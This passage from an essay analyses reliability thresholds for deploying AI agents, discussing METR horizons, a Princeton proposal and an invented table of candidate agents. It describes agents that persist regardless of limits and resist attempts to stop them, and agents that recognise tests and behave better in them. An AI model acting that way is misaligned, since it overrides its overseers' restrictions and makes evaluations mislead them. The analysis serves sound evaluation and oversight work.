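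Keeping the two kinds of evidence apart is sensible, because a horizon can't show what an agent will do when someone restricts it. But a horizon reflects persistence as well as capability, since an agent that gives up early gets a shorter one. If a new model's horizon grew because the model stopped giving up, an assessor who recorded only a gain in capability would miss the change in its behavior. The "willingness" Anthropic observed appeared on difficult tasks, where extra persistence would matter most. A large rise in the horizon is therefore a good reason to repeat the tests of stopping and restraint, even though it can't predict their results.

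Capability arguments are also becoming harder to support with measurements. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Anthropic turned to a staff survey because its tests had become too easy for a model. If assessors can no longer show that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, they will have to rely more on evidence about its propensities, which reliability metrics mostly don't provide.

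### Minimum thresholds before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial to real use, much as aviation requires certification. They would set higher thresholds for agents that act without review. In their submission to the US government, they say autonomous operation in critical settings will probably require success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and that no current agent comes close.

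If developers had to meet thresholds like these, they would train agents to pass them. A threshold for repeated success despite permanent faults would favour agents that find new routes to a target, and so select for goal-directedness. A threshold for outcome consistency alone wouldn't necessarily select for it, because a script that always fails would pass. A threshold for trajectory consistency might even exclude agents that change their methods when they need to.

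Suppose an organisation tests 100 candidate agents. Fifty give up easily, 25 persist within limits, and 25 persist regardless of limits. To pass, an agent must succeed repeatedly despite faults. Of the agents that give up easily, 40% pass, compared with 80% of the others.

| Type of agent | Candidates | Pass the reliability test | Also pass a stop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up easily | 50 | 20 | 20 |
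| Persists within limits | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Persists regardless of limits | 25 | 20 | 2 |

The reliability test raises the share of agents that ignore limits from 25% to 33%, although nobody intended to select for them. If the organisation adds a stop test that excludes 90% of these agents and none of the others, their share falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented too, and a real stop test would also exclude some agents that respect limits. But they suggest that the problem lies in using a reliability threshold alone. The Princeton proposal also includes a safety threshold, and the researchers warn that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for deployment. Their safety score would need to cover how the agent responds to attempts to stop or restrict it, which the τ-bench rules cover only in part.

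The best argument for consistency thresholds is that predictable agents are easier to oversee. Safety engineers often prefer a system that fails in known ways to one that fails less often but unpredictably, because they can prepare for known failures. Consistency also makes testing more informative. If an agent takes a forbidden action in every run of a task, the first test run will reveal it. If it does so in only 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that five test runs will all miss it. An inconsistent agent with a wrong target may do less harm in each run, but it's harder to catch before deployment.

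This reply is persuasive as long as agents behave the same in tests and in real use. If an agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, greater consistency there would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong conclusion. Predictability in the Princeton sense has also improved unevenly. Calibration is better, but on GAIA, agents have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, so a supervisor can't yet rely on them to ask for help at the right time.

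An agent that takes the same steps each time is also easier to oversee, but it is less able to get around unexpected obstacles. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues raise the possibility of agents that explore many strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan when deployed. The travel office could do this by having its agent work out a route through the airline's new website, asking an employee to approve the route, and then running it as a script. The deployed system would be highly reliable but hardly goal-directed. It would stop working the next time the website was redesigned, and customers would have to wait for a new route, but an employee would see that route before the system used it.
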